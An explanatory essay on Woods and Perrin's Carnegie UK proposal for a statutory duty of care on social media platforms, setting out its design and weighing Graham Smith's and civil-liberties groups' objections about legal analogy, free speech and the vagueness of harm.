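# Criticisms of Carnegie UK's duty-of-care model and Woods and Perrin's replies

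## What Woods and Perrin proposed

The Carnegie model is a proposal to make social media companies legally responsible for protecting the people their services affect. Lorna Woods, professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create the communications regulator Ofcom, developed it in 2018 and 2019 for the Carnegie UK Trust, a foundation of which Perrin is a trustee. They wanted Parliament to impose this duty of care and give a regulator, preferably Ofcom, the power to enforce it. The UK government proposed its own version of the duty in its *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), which led to the Online Safety Act 2023.

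The critics included a lawyer and three campaign groups. The lawyer, Graham Smith, writes about internet law on his blog, Cyberleagle. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, sent the government its *Response to Consultation on the Online Harms White Paper* (2019) in July 2019. Index on Censorship, a charity that publishes censored writers and artists, had sent its own response (2019) on 19 June. Big Brother Watch is a civil liberties group that campaigns mainly against state surveillance.

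### Duties of care, in the courts and in statute

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect others from a given kind of harm. It does not guarantee that nobody will be hurt. Woods and Perrin explained in *House of Lords Communications Committee Inquiry* (2018), their written evidence to the Lords, that the legal test is whether the person under the duty took enough care.

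The courts developed the idea through the tort of negligence, the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever carelessly caused the injury. Woods and Perrin's full paper, *Online harm reduction* (April 2019), lists four things a claimant has to prove: that the defendant owed them a duty to avoid the injury, that the defendant fell short of reasonable care, that this failure caused the damage, and that the damage was foreseeable. A social media user would struggle to prove several of these. Judges are reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they rarely hold one party liable for what another has done, as they usually would have to if a user sued a platform over abuse by another user.

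Parliament creates a statutory duty of care by passing an Act, so it can decide who owes the duty, to whom and for which harms, without waiting for judges to extend the case law. Woods and Perrin mainly had two Acts in mind. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires those who control premises to keep visitors reasonably safe, and injured visitors enforce this duty by suing. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers, and others affected by the business, so far as is reasonably practicable. A regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, enforces that duty by investigating, serving notices and, as a last resort, prosecuting.

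Woods and Perrin started from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and compared a social network to a place that a company owns and opens to the public. Under such a scheme, the regulator asks whether the company responded reasonably to a risk, and nobody has to show that a particular post injured a particular person.

### The model of April 2019

The duty would apply to services that let users communicate with one another and that show user-generated material publicly or to a large audience. Woods and Perrin left out the press and broadcasters, which have their own regulatory regimes. Under the wording they suggested as a starting point, an operator would have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its users are free from harm arising from the operation or use of the service. It would also have to run its business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, other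 people affected by the service do not suffer appreciable harm. The second requirement is deliberately weaker, as the 1974 Act also gives outsiders less protection than employees.

The duty would require only what is "reasonably practicable", which is less than everything possible. A company would not be in breach for declining a precaution whose cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, or for failing to guard against an unknown danger. What counts as reasonable would also depend on the company's size and audience. Woods and Perrin expected a general service open to children to tolerate very little harmful behaviour, while some specialist sites could allow robust or even aggressive exchanges within the law.

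Parliament would name the harms in broad terms, under six heads:

- harmful threats, including threats to kill, sexual threats, psychological harassment and hate crime, which Woods and Perrin wanted to extend to misogyny
- economic harms, such as fraud, scams and the sale of counterfeit goods
- harms to national security, meaning violent extremism, terrorism and state-sponsored cyber warfare
- emotional harm, which services should prevent from building up into a recognised psychiatric injury
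- harm to young people, from bullying and grooming to disturbing content
- harms to justice and democracy, including the intimidation of people in politics, disinformation and interference with trials

Some of these harms are crimes and some are not. The regulator would fill in the detail of the list and add new harms as they emerged. In doing so, it would follow the precautionary principle, which in its 2002 British version lets officials act before the science is certain if they have good reason to suspect harm. Companies would have to take reasonable steps against harms that the regulator had identified or that they could foresee themselves.

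Woods and Perrin borrowed a method from pollution control for running the scheme day to day. The regulator drafts a template for measuring harm and consults the public and the companies on it. Each company measures its own service against the template and publishes the results, which become the baseline. It then publishes a plan that sets out what it has already done, what it will do later, and how soon and how large an effect it expects. Users, victims, campaign groups and the regulator comment on the plan. The company carries it out and, after an interval, measures again. If harm has fallen, the company builds on what worked. If harm has risen or stayed level, it must plan again, and the regulator may decide that it is in breach.

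Companies would count what Woods and Perrin called "artefacts", meaning types of content, features such as a recommendation algorithm, and anything else likely to harm a given audience, rather than try to measure the effect on each individual. Sampling would be enough, so companies would not have to constantly monitor everything users post. The measurement would therefore include content, even though the regulator was to oversee systems and not make decisions about individual items of speech.

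Woods and Perrin wrote that a service would not satisfy the duty if it relied purely on user reports and on responding after the event. They suggested that the regulator could require companies to review the risks of new features before launch, publish a statement of those risks, give users tools to control what they see, and report twice a year on how they handle complaints.

The main penalty was a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, the same scale as in European data protection law. The regulator could also order a company to stop doing something, accept a binding promise to reduce harm, make the company display its offence on users' screens, or bring directors face to face with victims. The regulator would have to prove its case to the civil standard, and its decisions would be open to judicial review. Woods and Perrin also suggested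 fining directors personally. They were more wary of shutdowns and prison sentences, and did not settle whether an extreme case could justify either. Shutting down a platform over harm in one part of it, they argued, would deprive innocent users of their speech. They guessed that the whole scheme might fit into a bill of six sections and about thirty clauses.

### What changed after 2018

The model began as a series of blog posts in early 2018. The evidence to the Lords, dated 11 May 2018, gathered the posts into one text, which already contained the six categories of harm, the cycle of measurement and the scale of fines. Woods and Perrin changed four other features in their January update, *Internet Harm Reduction* (2019), and the April paper kept all four changes.

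In 2018 Woods and Perrin proposed that the duty cover only services with more than about a million users in the United Kingdom, and they named ten likely candidates, including Facebook, YouTube, Pinterest and LinkedIn. People they consulted objected that terrible harm to children could occur on small networks too. Woods and Perrin came to agree, remarking that even the smallest sandwich shops have to follow food hygiene rules. They changed the proposal so that every relevant service would owe the duty, but a company's size would affect how much it had to do.

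That revision weakened their case on free speech. In 2018 they had argued that a risk-managed approach aimed only at the largest providers preserved freedom of speech, and that material unacceptable on one platform might be accepted on another. From January 2019 their proposal applied the duty to the other platform as well. That platform could still be more permissive, but only if its audience or risks were different.

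The duty also came to cover people who do not use the service. Woods and Perrin gave the example of someone posting a woman's intimate images, without her consent, on a site she has never joined. They argued that the site's obligation to her should not depend on whether she had signed up.

Woods and Perrin had mostly treated messaging services as private, but they extended the scheme to services that allowed large or public groups. By then Telegram allowed groups of up to 100,000 people, and strangers could find and join groups on some services. One-to-one messages stayed outside the scheme. Neither the January nor the April paper set the number of members that would make a group large.

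Finally, in the January 2019 update, Woods and Perrin dropped the right of individuals to sue under the duty. The 2018 evidence had included this right for people who could show a systemic failing and not just one bad post. Woods and Perrin now argued that very few people could afford such a case without legal aid, and that private claims would make the regime complicated for companies and courts. In the April paper they also worried that claimants would add allegations of systemic failure to their existing claims over content, so that a company faced both at once. They proposed instead a "super-complaint", which would let designated organisations bring a problem to the regulator. Existing rights of action, for defamation for instance, would remain.

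### How the White Paper differed

The UK Government published its White Paper on 8 April 2019, shortly after the full Carnegie paper appeared, and proposed a broadly similar scheme. Companies of all sizes would have a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep users safe and to prevent activity on their services from directly harming others. An independent regulator would enforce the duty. In a statement that day, Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019), Woods and Perrin called the plan "a powerful, systems-based proposal".

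The government's proposals differed more in the details. They included search engines, about which Woods and Perrin were undecided, and left open whether Ofcom or a new body should be the regulator. They also listed more than twenty kinds of content and activity, whereas Woods and Perrin had six broad categories of harm. The government sorted its list into harms with a clear definition, harms with a less clear one, and legal material unsuitable for children. Some of the second group was "legal but harmful", meaning content that breaks no law but that a platform might have to act on because of its effects. The government promised stricter requirements for clearly illegal content and activity.

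The government's White Paper largely dropped economic harm. *Response to The Online Harms White Paper*, Carnegie UK Trust's full consultation response of June 2019, objected that the government had explicitly excluded it. This slightly overstates the exclusion, which covers harms to organisations. But the White Paper's list of harms also omits fraud against individuals, so the objection is still right in practice.

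The April model and the White Paper differed more over codes of practice. In the April model, the industry would develop the codes through its own work on reducing harm, and the regulator could endorse them. In the White Paper, the regulator would decide what the codes contained, and a company that departed from them would have to justify its alternative. The Home Secretary would have to approve the codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse. Carnegie UK Trust opposed this outright, arguing that a minister should not draft or approve codes about speech, however extreme the speech.

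Woods and Perrin thought, mainly because of the codes, that the White Paper leaned towards notice and takedown, the older arrangement in which someone reports an item and the platform removes it. The government had sketched codes for eleven types of content, each with its own list of actions, so a company would have to categorise a post before it knew what to do. The actions tended towards moderation and removal. The Trust wanted codes that applied across the categories and dealt with processes such as risk assessment. It pointed out that the White Paper did not require companies to carry out a thorough risk assessment, although everything else in the Carnegie model follows from one. It also worried that references to "proactive" action on many kinds of content could amount to a demand for upload filters, which check material before it appears.

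The White Paper contains evidence for a more generous reading. The UK Government wrote that the codes would cover systems, procedures and investment, that the regulator could ask companies to explain their algorithms, and that it would not compel general monitoring of communications. But in the same chapter the Government proposed that companies report on the tools they used to block or remove harmful content as well as illegal content, which could also be read as a takedown regime.

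Woods and Perrin did not think the government had intended that. After Jeremy Wright, the Culture Secretary, gave evidence to a Commons committee on 8 May 2019, they accepted that he meant systemic regulation, which covers how a service is designed and run rather than individual posts. They complained that the White Paper did not explain this. Carnegie UK Trust wrote that many of its own objections would no longer apply if the government had described the duty as Woods and Perrin had. It asked the minister to clarify the matter promptly, partly to answer free-expression groups that feared platforms would remove legitimate material as a precaution. In a note, it named Open Rights Group and Article 19 among these groups.

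Woods and Perrin went further in a shorter response of 18 June, *The Online Harms White Paper*, written with the Carnegie associate Maeve Walsh (Woods, Perrin and Walsh 2019). They warned that without urgent clarification the government had exposed itself to "(legitimate)" criticism that its regime was about moderation, censorship and takedown. In calling the criticism legitimate, they conceded a fault in the government's White Paper but none in their own model.

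The consultation closed on 1 July 2019. The government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, and Parliament was still scrutinising it that October, when Carnegie UK Trust submitted *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021) to a parliamentary inquiry. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, as the University of Essex records in *Tracking the work of Professor Lorna Woods OBE and colleagues*. Open Rights Group and Index on Censorship made their submissions in the summer of 2019, so their criticisms address the consultation paper rather than the later Bill or Act.

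## Does the law on safe premises carry over to speech?

In October 2018, six months before the White Paper, Graham Smith challenged the legal comparison on which Woods and Perrin had based their proposal. His post, *Take care with that social media duty of care*, appeared on Cyberleagle and then on the media-law blog Inforrm. He was responding to the evidence they had given the Lords that May, so he was criticising the Carnegie model itself.

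According to that evidence, a social network is a public place that a company owns, like an office, a bar or a theme park. The law makes those who run such places take care that the people who use them are safe, so on this argument companies that run social networks should owe their users a similar duty.

Woods and Perrin wanted to get away from a long-running dispute over whether a platform is a publisher, answerable for everything it carries, or an intermediary that merely passes it on. They thought it led only to arguments about removing platforms' legal immunity and about how anyone could regulate so many posts. Woods made the case for the comparison again in February 2019, in the International Institute of Communications' *Platforms Are Public Spaces, So Let's Treat Them Like One*. She proposed focusing on each provider's responsibility for the platform it provides.

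Politicians liked the idea of treating online and offline harms alike. Jeremy Wright wrote that it was unsustainable to control harms offline and leave the same harms uncontrolled online, and the Lords Communications Committee called for "the same level of protection" online and offline. Smith (2019), in *A Ten Point Rule of Law Test for a Social Media Duty of Care*, predicted that the government's coming proposals would go well beyond any comparable duty offline. He had given most of his reasons in the October post.

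### What an occupier has to prevent

Smith partly accepted the comparison. He thought a distributor of books or newspapers was a good model for a platform, since both spread information, and the law had long limited distributors' liability for what they carried. But he conceded that social media, like a bar and unlike a distributor, is a place where people meet and may come into conflict. His objection was to the duty that Woods and Perrin attached to the place.

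An occupier's duty covers personal injury and damage to property. It concerns the state of the premises and activities connected with occupying them, such as allowing speedboats on a lake where people swim. It does not require warnings about obvious dangers. Smith pointed out that when Parliament passed the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 to abolish fine distinctions between types of visitor, it did not change the kinds of harm covered. He acknowledged that some online harms, such as grooming, are matters of safety in this sense. Most of the harms on Woods and Perrin's list, which includes counterfeiting and the intimidation of politicians, fall outside it.

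He took the general principle from *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). An investor had bought shares in a company on the strength of its audited accounts and sued the auditors, alleging that the accounts overstated its profits. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty. Lord Bridge said that a court deciding whether one person owes another a duty of care must always ask what kind of damage the duty is meant to prevent. A duty to prevent broken legs therefore does not by itself support a duty to prevent distress.

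Physical premises and social networks also differ in who does the harm. When a visitor trips on a loose paving stone, only the visitor and the occupier are involved, whereas on a social network one user usually harms another. Courts do sometimes require an occupier to guard against one visitor harming another, and Smith described two such cases in detail.

In *Everett v Comojo*, a guest at a members' club stabbed two others, who argued that the owners should have prevented it. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty similar to an occupier's, but had not breached it. Nothing had suggested that the man was about to turn violent. A waitress had become worried and gone to speak to the manager, but she would not have been at fault if she had done nothing. The judge suggested that the precautions a club must take would depend on its history. A club with no record of trouble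 might only have to train staff to watch for it, while one where people had brought in weapons might have to search guests at the door.

In *Cunningham v Reading Football Club*, a court held the club liable after visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off its "appallingly dilapidated" terraces and threw them, injuring a policeman. The club knew that the crowd was very likely to include violent people. Fans had done the same thing at the ground less than four months earlier, and the club had taken no steps to make it harder.

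Smith used these cases to show how narrow the duty is, but they also partly support Woods and Perrin. In *Everett*, the judge described a duty that grows with the known risk, which is close to the one they wanted. In *Cunningham*, the club was at fault because the missiles came from its own neglected ground. A company that knows its recommendation system keeps steering hostile crowds towards particular people is in a somewhat similar position to the club. But both cases concerned bodily injury, and Smith wrote that the occupier of a park "owes no duty to check what visitors are saying to each other".

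English law imposes wider duties in closer relationships, such as between employer and employee or school and pupil. It may also hold someone responsible for another person's wrongdoing because of the relationship between them. Smith's example was a borstal, a prison for young offenders, which owed a duty to a member of the public whose property an escaped inmate had damaged. He did not think any of these relationships resembled the one between the occupier of a public place and a visitor.

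### When the injury comes from words

Smith accepted that words can be a means of doing something, such as harassing or intimidating someone, and that this matters as much online as offline. He objected to treating offensive speech in general as a physical danger, because anyone can see a knife wound, whereas the effect of words depends on how a person understands and reacts to them. A platform under the proposed duty would have to predict how one stranger's words might affect another.

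His main authority was *Rhodes v OPO*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. A man had written a memoir describing in blunt, graphic terms the sexual abuse he suffered as a child. The claim, brought on behalf of his child, was that reading the book would cause the child psychiatric harm. It relied on an old exception to the usual rules, which lets someone recover damages for psychiatric illness if another person deliberately caused them severe distress. The Court of Appeal had allowed only a toned-down version, but the Supreme Court judges wrote that "to lighten the darkness would reduce its effect." They let the author publish in full because he had a right to tell his story in his own language and the public had an interest in hearing it.

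*Rhodes* shows that a real risk of psychiatric harm is not enough to justify suppressing speech, but it is less useful against the Carnegie list as a whole. The judges found it hard to imagine liability for speech that was not deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive, and much of what Woods and Perrin wanted companies to reduce, such as threats, scams and harassment, falls into those categories. The case counts most heavily against the parts of the list about emotional harm and disturbing content, where a truthful account might upset a reader.

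### Whose cost is it?

Woods and Perrin also made an economic argument in their 2018 evidence. They described online harms as external costs of the companies' products, meaning costs that fall on other people. A duty of care would return those costs to the companies, just as the "polluter pays" principle makes a factory pay for the damage its waste causes. The market would then work better, because society would no longer be subsidising the companies.

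Smith replied that this assumes the platform produces the costs, when its users may be producing them. He compared the mistake to equating a locomotive's sparks with what its passengers say to each other. He also noted that duties of care were never meant to make people bear every external cost they create. Calling something an external cost does not show that it is a harm, or that a duty of care is the right way to deal with it.

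The April 2019 paper does not settle whether the harm comes from users or companies. In its introduction, Woods and Perrin wrote that individuals do not bear the costs of what they do on social media, which places the source with users, as Smith did. A few lines later they blamed the companies' growth models and design decisions. Both can be true of the same abuse if a user writes it and a ranking system then shows it to a hundred thousand people. The polluter-pays principle supports charging the company for the damage its system added, but gives much less reason to charge a company for abuse that would have done as much damage on a plain message board. Parliament might still put the duty on that company because it can reduce the harm more cheaply than anyone else, but that argument does not rest on the polluter-pays principle.

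### The answer in the April 2019 paper

Woods and Perrin cited *Everett* and *Caparo* in the paper and answered several of the points Smith had made, but they did not name him in the text or its 226 endnotes.

Woods and Perrin mainly replied that a statute can fix the defects of judge-made law. They largely agreed with Smith about those defects, although they cited *Everett* to show that courts have not ruled out liability for what a third party does.

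Smith had already objected to an earlier version of this argument, in which Woods and Perrin wrote that the common law would be "insufficient" in most social media cases, partly because of how it treats non-physical injury. Smith said that this assumed its conclusion, since the common law falls short only if a duty of care ought to cover non-physical harm. In April, Woods and Perrin repeated the argument without directly answering this objection.

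One of Woods and Perrin's examples supports Smith. They presented the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 as a case of Parliament repairing the common law, and quoted the Lord Chancellor, Viscount Kilmuir, who said of the old categories of visitor that they "tend to embarrass justice". Parliament simplified the rules about whom an occupier must protect but did not change the kinds of harm the duty covered, as Smith had said.

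The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a better precedent than the law on occupiers. Section 2 covers employees' health, safety and welfare, while section 3 protects outsiders only from risks to their health or safety. Woods and Perrin likened a platform's users to employees, because both have a contract with the company, and non-users to the outsiders in section 3. They also noted that the Health and Safety Executive has some experience of reducing emotional harm at work. Safety law is therefore less confined to physical injury than the law on occupiers alone would suggest.

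Smith discussed the 1974 Act only briefly, but he made a good point that the duty to protect welfare belongs to the employment relationship, which is much closer than that between a visitor and a public place. A contract cannot explain the difference, because someone who buys a theme park ticket has a contract with the park, yet the park does not become responsible for her general welfare. If users are more like the outsiders in section 3 than employees, the Act is a precedent for protecting their health, plausibly including their mental health, but hardly for protecting them from counterfeit handbags or disinformation.

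The test of what is "reasonably practicable" raises another problem, because it excuses a company from a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. That makes sense for guards on machines, but when a precaution also removes lawful speech, the same test would require platforms to accept a good deal of that loss. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights instead starts from the right to free expression and allows only limits that are necessary and proportionate. Woods and Perrin said that the regulator would have to follow the Human Rights Act and balance competing rights, but to do so it would have to correct the test they had borrowed.

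Woods and Perrin found a precedent for responsibility over other people's conduct in the Environmental Protection Act 1990. Businesses that handle waste must take reasonable steps to stop others from breaking certain rules about it, and a householder can be prosecuted if a builder illegally dumps the household's rubbish. But the householder chooses the builder and hands over the rubbish, while an open platform accepts almost anyone who signs up.

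Woods and Perrin's argument from design does more to answer Smith. They drew on Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar who argued that computer code shapes what people do online, much as a building's architecture shapes what they do inside it. A company decides what its software shows people, what its terms of service allow and how much it spends on enforcing them. Woods and Perrin quoted Sean Parker, a co-founder of Facebook, who said the company had built "a social-validation feedback loop" that exploited a weakness in human psychology. They concluded that companies should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks of such choices.

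In their summary they went further and wrote that everything that happens on a service results from corporate decisions. That is too strong, and elsewhere in the paper they denied that design determines what users do. A company can make an insult more likely or more visible, but someone still has to write it. Even so, the argument improves the analogy with safe premises, because a company would be answering for its own conduct, as Reading Football Club answered for its terraces. The old rule against policing visitors' conversation would then matter less. Smith later disputed whether rules about design can avoid judgements about content.

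Finally, Woods and Perrin pointed to the criminal law, which had come to recognise emotional harm in offences such as stalking, harassment and controlling or coercive behaviour. They argued that one would expect criminal law to require more serious harm than civil law, so it was odd for civil law to insist on a recognised psychiatric injury. These offences do show that Parliament regards some emotional harm as serious enough to legislate about, but they punish the stalker or abuser rather than the owner of the place where the harm happened. Smith had also objected to holding the owner responsible. It is also unclear whether anyone can define emotional harm precisely enough for a regulator.

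### Nails and tweets

Smith returned to the subject in his June 2019 submission on the White Paper, *Speech is not a tripping hazard*, which he later excerpted in a retrospective for Inforrm (2023). He argued that the government was proposing a kind of duty that generally does not exist offline, even for physical injury. People ordinarily have a duty to avoid injuring others, but not to stop someone else from doing so.

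He also argued that safety law is a poor fit for speech. "A tweet is not a projecting nail to be hammered back into place," he wrote. Fixing the nail benefits everyone, but removing a post that some people find harmful also deprives people who wanted to read it.

Safety rules often disadvantage someone too, so the contrast with speech rules is a little too neat. A ban on speedboats, for example, benefits swimmers but disadvantages speedboat owners. The reader of a deleted post also loses something, but Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the reader's interest in receiving it. A regulator can give the enjoyment of speedboating whatever weight it likes, but it needs a legal justification for restricting speech.

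Open Rights Group had applied similar reasoning to the Carnegie model itself. Open Rights Group's *Perrin and Woods Duty of Care*, a page on its wiki that quotes both the 2018 evidence and Smith's reply, gives the proposal credit for getting past the argument about publishers. It then lists what duties of care normally take for granted:

- The responsible party has a clear and direct relationship with the person at risk.
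- The nature of the harm is clear.
- The responsible party can manage the harm by acting beforehand.
- People agree that the harmful event should not happen, even if they disagree about who should prevent it.
- Nobody is likely to defend a right to do the harmful thing, or to deny that it is harmful.
- It is possible to establish that harm has occurred, as with an injury or a financial loss.
- The duty does not usually involve hostile people who are trying to cause the harm.
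- The responsible party is not usually managing relations between other people.
- The duty does not usually affect free expression, except in very close relationships such as employment.

These are features of the typical duty, and the law already makes exceptions to some of them. The football club had to plan for hostile people, and both it and the members' club had to consider what some visitors might do to others. A duty is harder to apply without agreement that the event is harmful and that nobody has a right to cause it. Nobody defends a right to commit fraud, for example. Open Rights Group thought that platforms already behaved as if they had a duty of care over fraud, spam and images of child abuse, because such crime disrupts their business. It expected much more dispute over hate speech, misogyny and bullying, where users contest both the harm and the decision to remove a post.

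The group suggested that it would be more sensible for platforms to owe each party to a dispute a duty to handle the complaint fairly, which they can control. It also complained that Woods and Perrin had mostly compared social media with industries where speech is not at stake. The April paper partly answers this complaint by discussing broadcasting, where Ofcom develops detailed content standards from broad principles in statute. It does not answer the group's harder question of why governments that refrain from regulating the press should regulate the speech of millions of citizens.

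Some academic lawyers shared these doubts. Harbinja and Leiser (2022), in *[Redacted]*, wrote that their objections to the White Paper still applied to the Online Safety Bill. One was that a duty of care would turn platforms from places where people exercise their right to speak into places where the state makes companies decide what is harmful. They were criticising the government's plans, but their objection also applies to the original analogy, because the law of premises does not require a theme park, under threat of a fine, to decide which of its visitors' opinions might hurt someone.

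### An old duty or a new one?

The analogy can support two claims. One is that existing law already contains a duty like the one Woods and Perrin proposed, so Parliament would only be extending it to the internet. Smith was right to reject this claim, and the April paper largely supports him, since it argues for a statute precisely because the common law would not be enough.

The other claim is that Parliament would be justified in creating a new duty. Smith's cases cannot refute that, because Parliament can go further than the courts, as it did in 1974 and 1990. But the analogy cannot prove it either. Smith observed in June 2019 that duties of care are limited for policy reasons, which do not disappear because the setting is online. Anyone who wants to remove a limit has to address the reason for it separately for each kind of harm. Woods and Perrin made a reasonable start on this for design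 that foreseeably makes abuse worse, and for emotional harm that criminal law already recognises. They did much less for economic harm and harm to democracy, where neither occupiers' liability nor workplace safety offers much of a model.

Smith later allowed for a narrower duty. In a February 2022 post about the draft Bill, excerpted by Inforrm, he said that some activities, "around algorithms, perhaps", might create risks that could justify a preventive duty by analogy with offline law. He thought the kind of harm might still fall outside what such a duty could properly cover. He added that a service which did nothing to create such risks should then be exempt, whereas the draft Bill treated merely giving people somewhere to speak as a risky activity. The same objection applies to the later Carnegie model, although that model would have required little of a small, low-risk forum.

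The government moved some way towards its critics' position. In December 2020 it limited harm to a foreseeable risk of a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on individuals. In *The Online Harms Edifice Takes Shape*, Smith (2020) acknowledged this as a partial improvement. The government later replaced the single duty of care with a series of more specific ones. At the Bill's committee stage in the House of Lords in April 2023, a backbench amendment proposed restricting its general definition of harm to physical harm, roughly the limit that the law on safe premises had always set.

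## Can harm be defined clearly enough to be law?

Even if Parliament is free to create a new duty, it must make clear what the duty requires. Smith addressed this problem in March 2019, a month before the White Paper, in his *Ten Point Rule of Law Test*. He wrote it to judge the government's coming proposals, with the duties of care then under public discussion in mind, including the Carnegie model.

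Smith distinguished a vague law from a broad one. Parliament can pass a law that is broad but clear, and people can then debate whether it is a good law. He argued that a law should fail before anyone debates its merits if nobody can tell what it covers.

Smith relied on two House of Lords cases. In *R v Rimmington*, the judges quoted an American judgment, *Grayned*, on how vague laws leave police, judges and juries to settle basic policy case by case, possibly in arbitrary or unequal ways. Courts mostly raise this objection against criminal offences, so Smith added *Black-Clawson*, a civil case from 1975. In that case, Lord Diplock said that citizens should be able to know the legal consequences of an action before committing to it.

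Smith thought the person posting needs this certainty even though a duty of care would bind the platform, because the platform would be acting on their speech in order to obey the law. Platforms already remove lawful posts under their own rules, and in a later submission on video-sharing services, *Response by Smith, Mr G to Ofcom Call for Evidence on AVMSD* (2020), he accepted that this does not normally interfere with users' fundamental rights. He argued that removal under a legal duty is different because the state has imposed the duty. This distinction is sound in principle, though a user whose post disappears will rarely know why the platform removed it.

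### The ten tests

Smith wanted the law to be certain and precise about ten things, which fall into five groups:

- **Who is covered:** which operators owe the duty, and to whom they owe it.
- **What counts as harm:** which effects on a reader count, and which speech or conduct counts as causing them.
- **How much risk is enough:** how likely the harm must be, what sort of reader the operator should imagine, and whether the harm must be connected to a particular feature of the platform.
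- **What the operator must do:** which circumstances trigger the duty, and which steps it then requires.
- **How much lawful speech may suffer:** how those steps would affect users whom the speech would not harm, and whether a risk to lawful speech could cancel the duty.

In *The Rule of Law and the Online Harms White Paper* (May 2019), Smith applied the tests to the government's plan. It failed eight and narrowly passed two. It passed one because it was clear that companies would owe the duty to nobody in particular, since no user could sue for a breach. It passed the other because it clearly set no limit on which speech might count as harmful. Smith called the treatment of harm itself an obvious fail, because the government had not defined harm and had included threats to "our way of life in the UK".

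Open Rights Group similarly complained in *ORG Regulation Report II* (2020) that the harms listed in the White Paper were "often vague and general". It added that the government had not shown how restricting such content might work in law.

Smith did not mark the Carnegie paper this way. It would probably have done better on the first test, because Woods and Perrin described the services they wanted to cover in some detail. But Smith had already dismissed "harm to society" as hopelessly vague, and Woods and Perrin introduced their category of harms to justice and democracy as concerning society as a whole.

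### Leaving the detail to a regulator

Smith expected supporters of a duty of care to reply that a regulator would fill in the detail. He objected that a regulator can turn a vague instruction into something that looks like a rule, but the rule will still rest on the regulator's subjective judgement. "The regulator is not an alchemist," he wrote. He also saw no reason why Parliament should be freer to hand basic policy to a regulator than to a police officer, a judge or a jury.

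Smith had made a wider case against regulators in October 2018 in *A Lord Chamberlain for the internet?*, which Inforrm later excerpted. The Lord Chamberlain was the royal official who censored plays until Parliament ended the practice with the *Theatres Act 1968*, which left theatres subject only to the general law. Smith wanted internet users to have the same freedom, under laws that apply to everyone and say precisely what they prohibit. A regulator, by contrast, pursues broadly stated goals and needs discretion to do so. The title is a little unfair to Woods and Perrin, because their regulator would not have ruled on individual posts as the Lord Chamberlain ruled on individual plays.

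The comparison with a jury also goes too far, because a regulator can publish a code before anyone posts, whereas a jury decides afterwards. A good code could therefore give people much of the notice that Lord Diplock wanted. It would not answer the objection in *Grayned*, because an unelected body would still decide what counts as harm.

### A post about dieting

Suppose a woman posts that she has lived on 500 calories a day for a month and has never felt better. She has broken no law. Most people scroll past, but one reader with anorexia takes the post as encouragement.

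The relevant category in the Carnegie list is emotional harm, in which Woods and Perrin expressly included harm to vulnerable people in connection with anorexia. A platform therefore knows that it has to consider these people and roughly what kind of effect matters.

The woman learns much less, because Woods and Perrin named the reader's illness but did not describe the speech that makes it worse. Her post might count as harmful, but so might a recovery diary, an advertisement for a slimming plan or a news report on eating disorders. They also did not settle how likely the harm must be, or whether one vulnerable reader among ten thousand is enough. The answer would also vary between services.

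She also cannot tell what the platform would do. It might leave the post up, show it to fewer people, offer readers a filter or delete it, and any of these might be a "reasonable" step. Woods and Perrin suggested that companies could work with the regulator and civil society on model standards of care for high-risk subjects, including anorexia. Those standards might eventually settle the question, but Parliament would have passed the law before knowing the answer. Woods and Perrin gave the least detail on the last pair of tests. They required the regulator to balance competing rights but did not indicate how much weight to give the interests of other dieters against those of the reader with anorexia.

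Woods and Perrin might reply that a single post is the wrong example, because they were more concerned with a system that sends hundreds of similar posts to someone who is ill. That risk is more serious and easier to foresee. Even so, the company would need to know which posts count as similar, unless it limited repetition of every subject, including harmless ones such as gardening. Smith made this point in November 2021 about Carnegie's own example of repeated self-harm content.

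Smith's Ofcom submission contained about thirty examples of his own, including a survivor's explicit account of childhood abuse, a denial that a Covid-19 vaccine works and the tweet "Come, friendly bombs, and fall on Lunar House!" Smith did not give his view of any of them. He wanted to know whether anyone could predict how Ofcom would judge each example, and explain that judgment well enough to predict the next.

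One of his examples partly weakens his argument, because it shows that general laws about speech can be vague too. A man who joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport was convicted under the Communications Act 2003, and a higher court then overturned the conviction. Parliament had written the offence and ordinary courts had applied it, yet the man could hardly have known beforehand whether his joke was lawful. But he had a court to decide that question, whereas the woman in the dieting example would have only the platform's decision and its complaints process.

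### Woods and Perrin's answer

In their April 2019 paper, published a few weeks after the ten tests, Woods and Perrin briefly discussed the difficulty of defining harm, but did not mention Smith or work through his list. They defended leaving the detail to an independent regulator, partly because it would keep politicians out of decisions about what people may say. In their experience, competent regulators had little trouble working out what harm meant.

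Woods and Perrin's main evidence was broadcasting regulation. Since the Communications Act 2003, Ofcom has had to protect audiences from "offensive and harmful material" by applying generally accepted standards. They quoted Baroness Grender, who had asked the House of Lords why Parliament understood harm in 2003 but now seemed unsure what it was. They added that Ofcom's broadcasting task was harder because it had to judge offence as well as harm.

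They also cited the European Union's revised rules for video-sharing platforms, which they described as "reasonably open-textured". The rules are broadly worded for children, whom platforms must protect from material that may impair their physical, mental or moral development. For the general public, they cover incitement to violence or hatred and certain criminal content. The dieting post would fall outside those categories, so the rules are a weaker precedent for a duty to protect adults from emotional harm.

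Woods and Perrin thought emotional harm could be defined in a way that excluded the ordinary annoyances of life. They offered a judge's phrase, "grievous non-physical reaction", as a possible model. That wording would rule out a complaint about a rude reply, but it would not help with the dieting post, where the reaction may well be grievous and it is unclear whether the speaker should bear the consequences.

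Codes written under the Carnegie model would also have been less complete than this answer implies. Companies would have had to deal with harms they could foresee themselves, so a user could read every code and still not know the full extent of the duty. Woods and Perrin also wanted to shorten the usual consultations on codes because the industry moves quickly. That is sensible for a safety regulator, but it makes the rules harder to know in advance.

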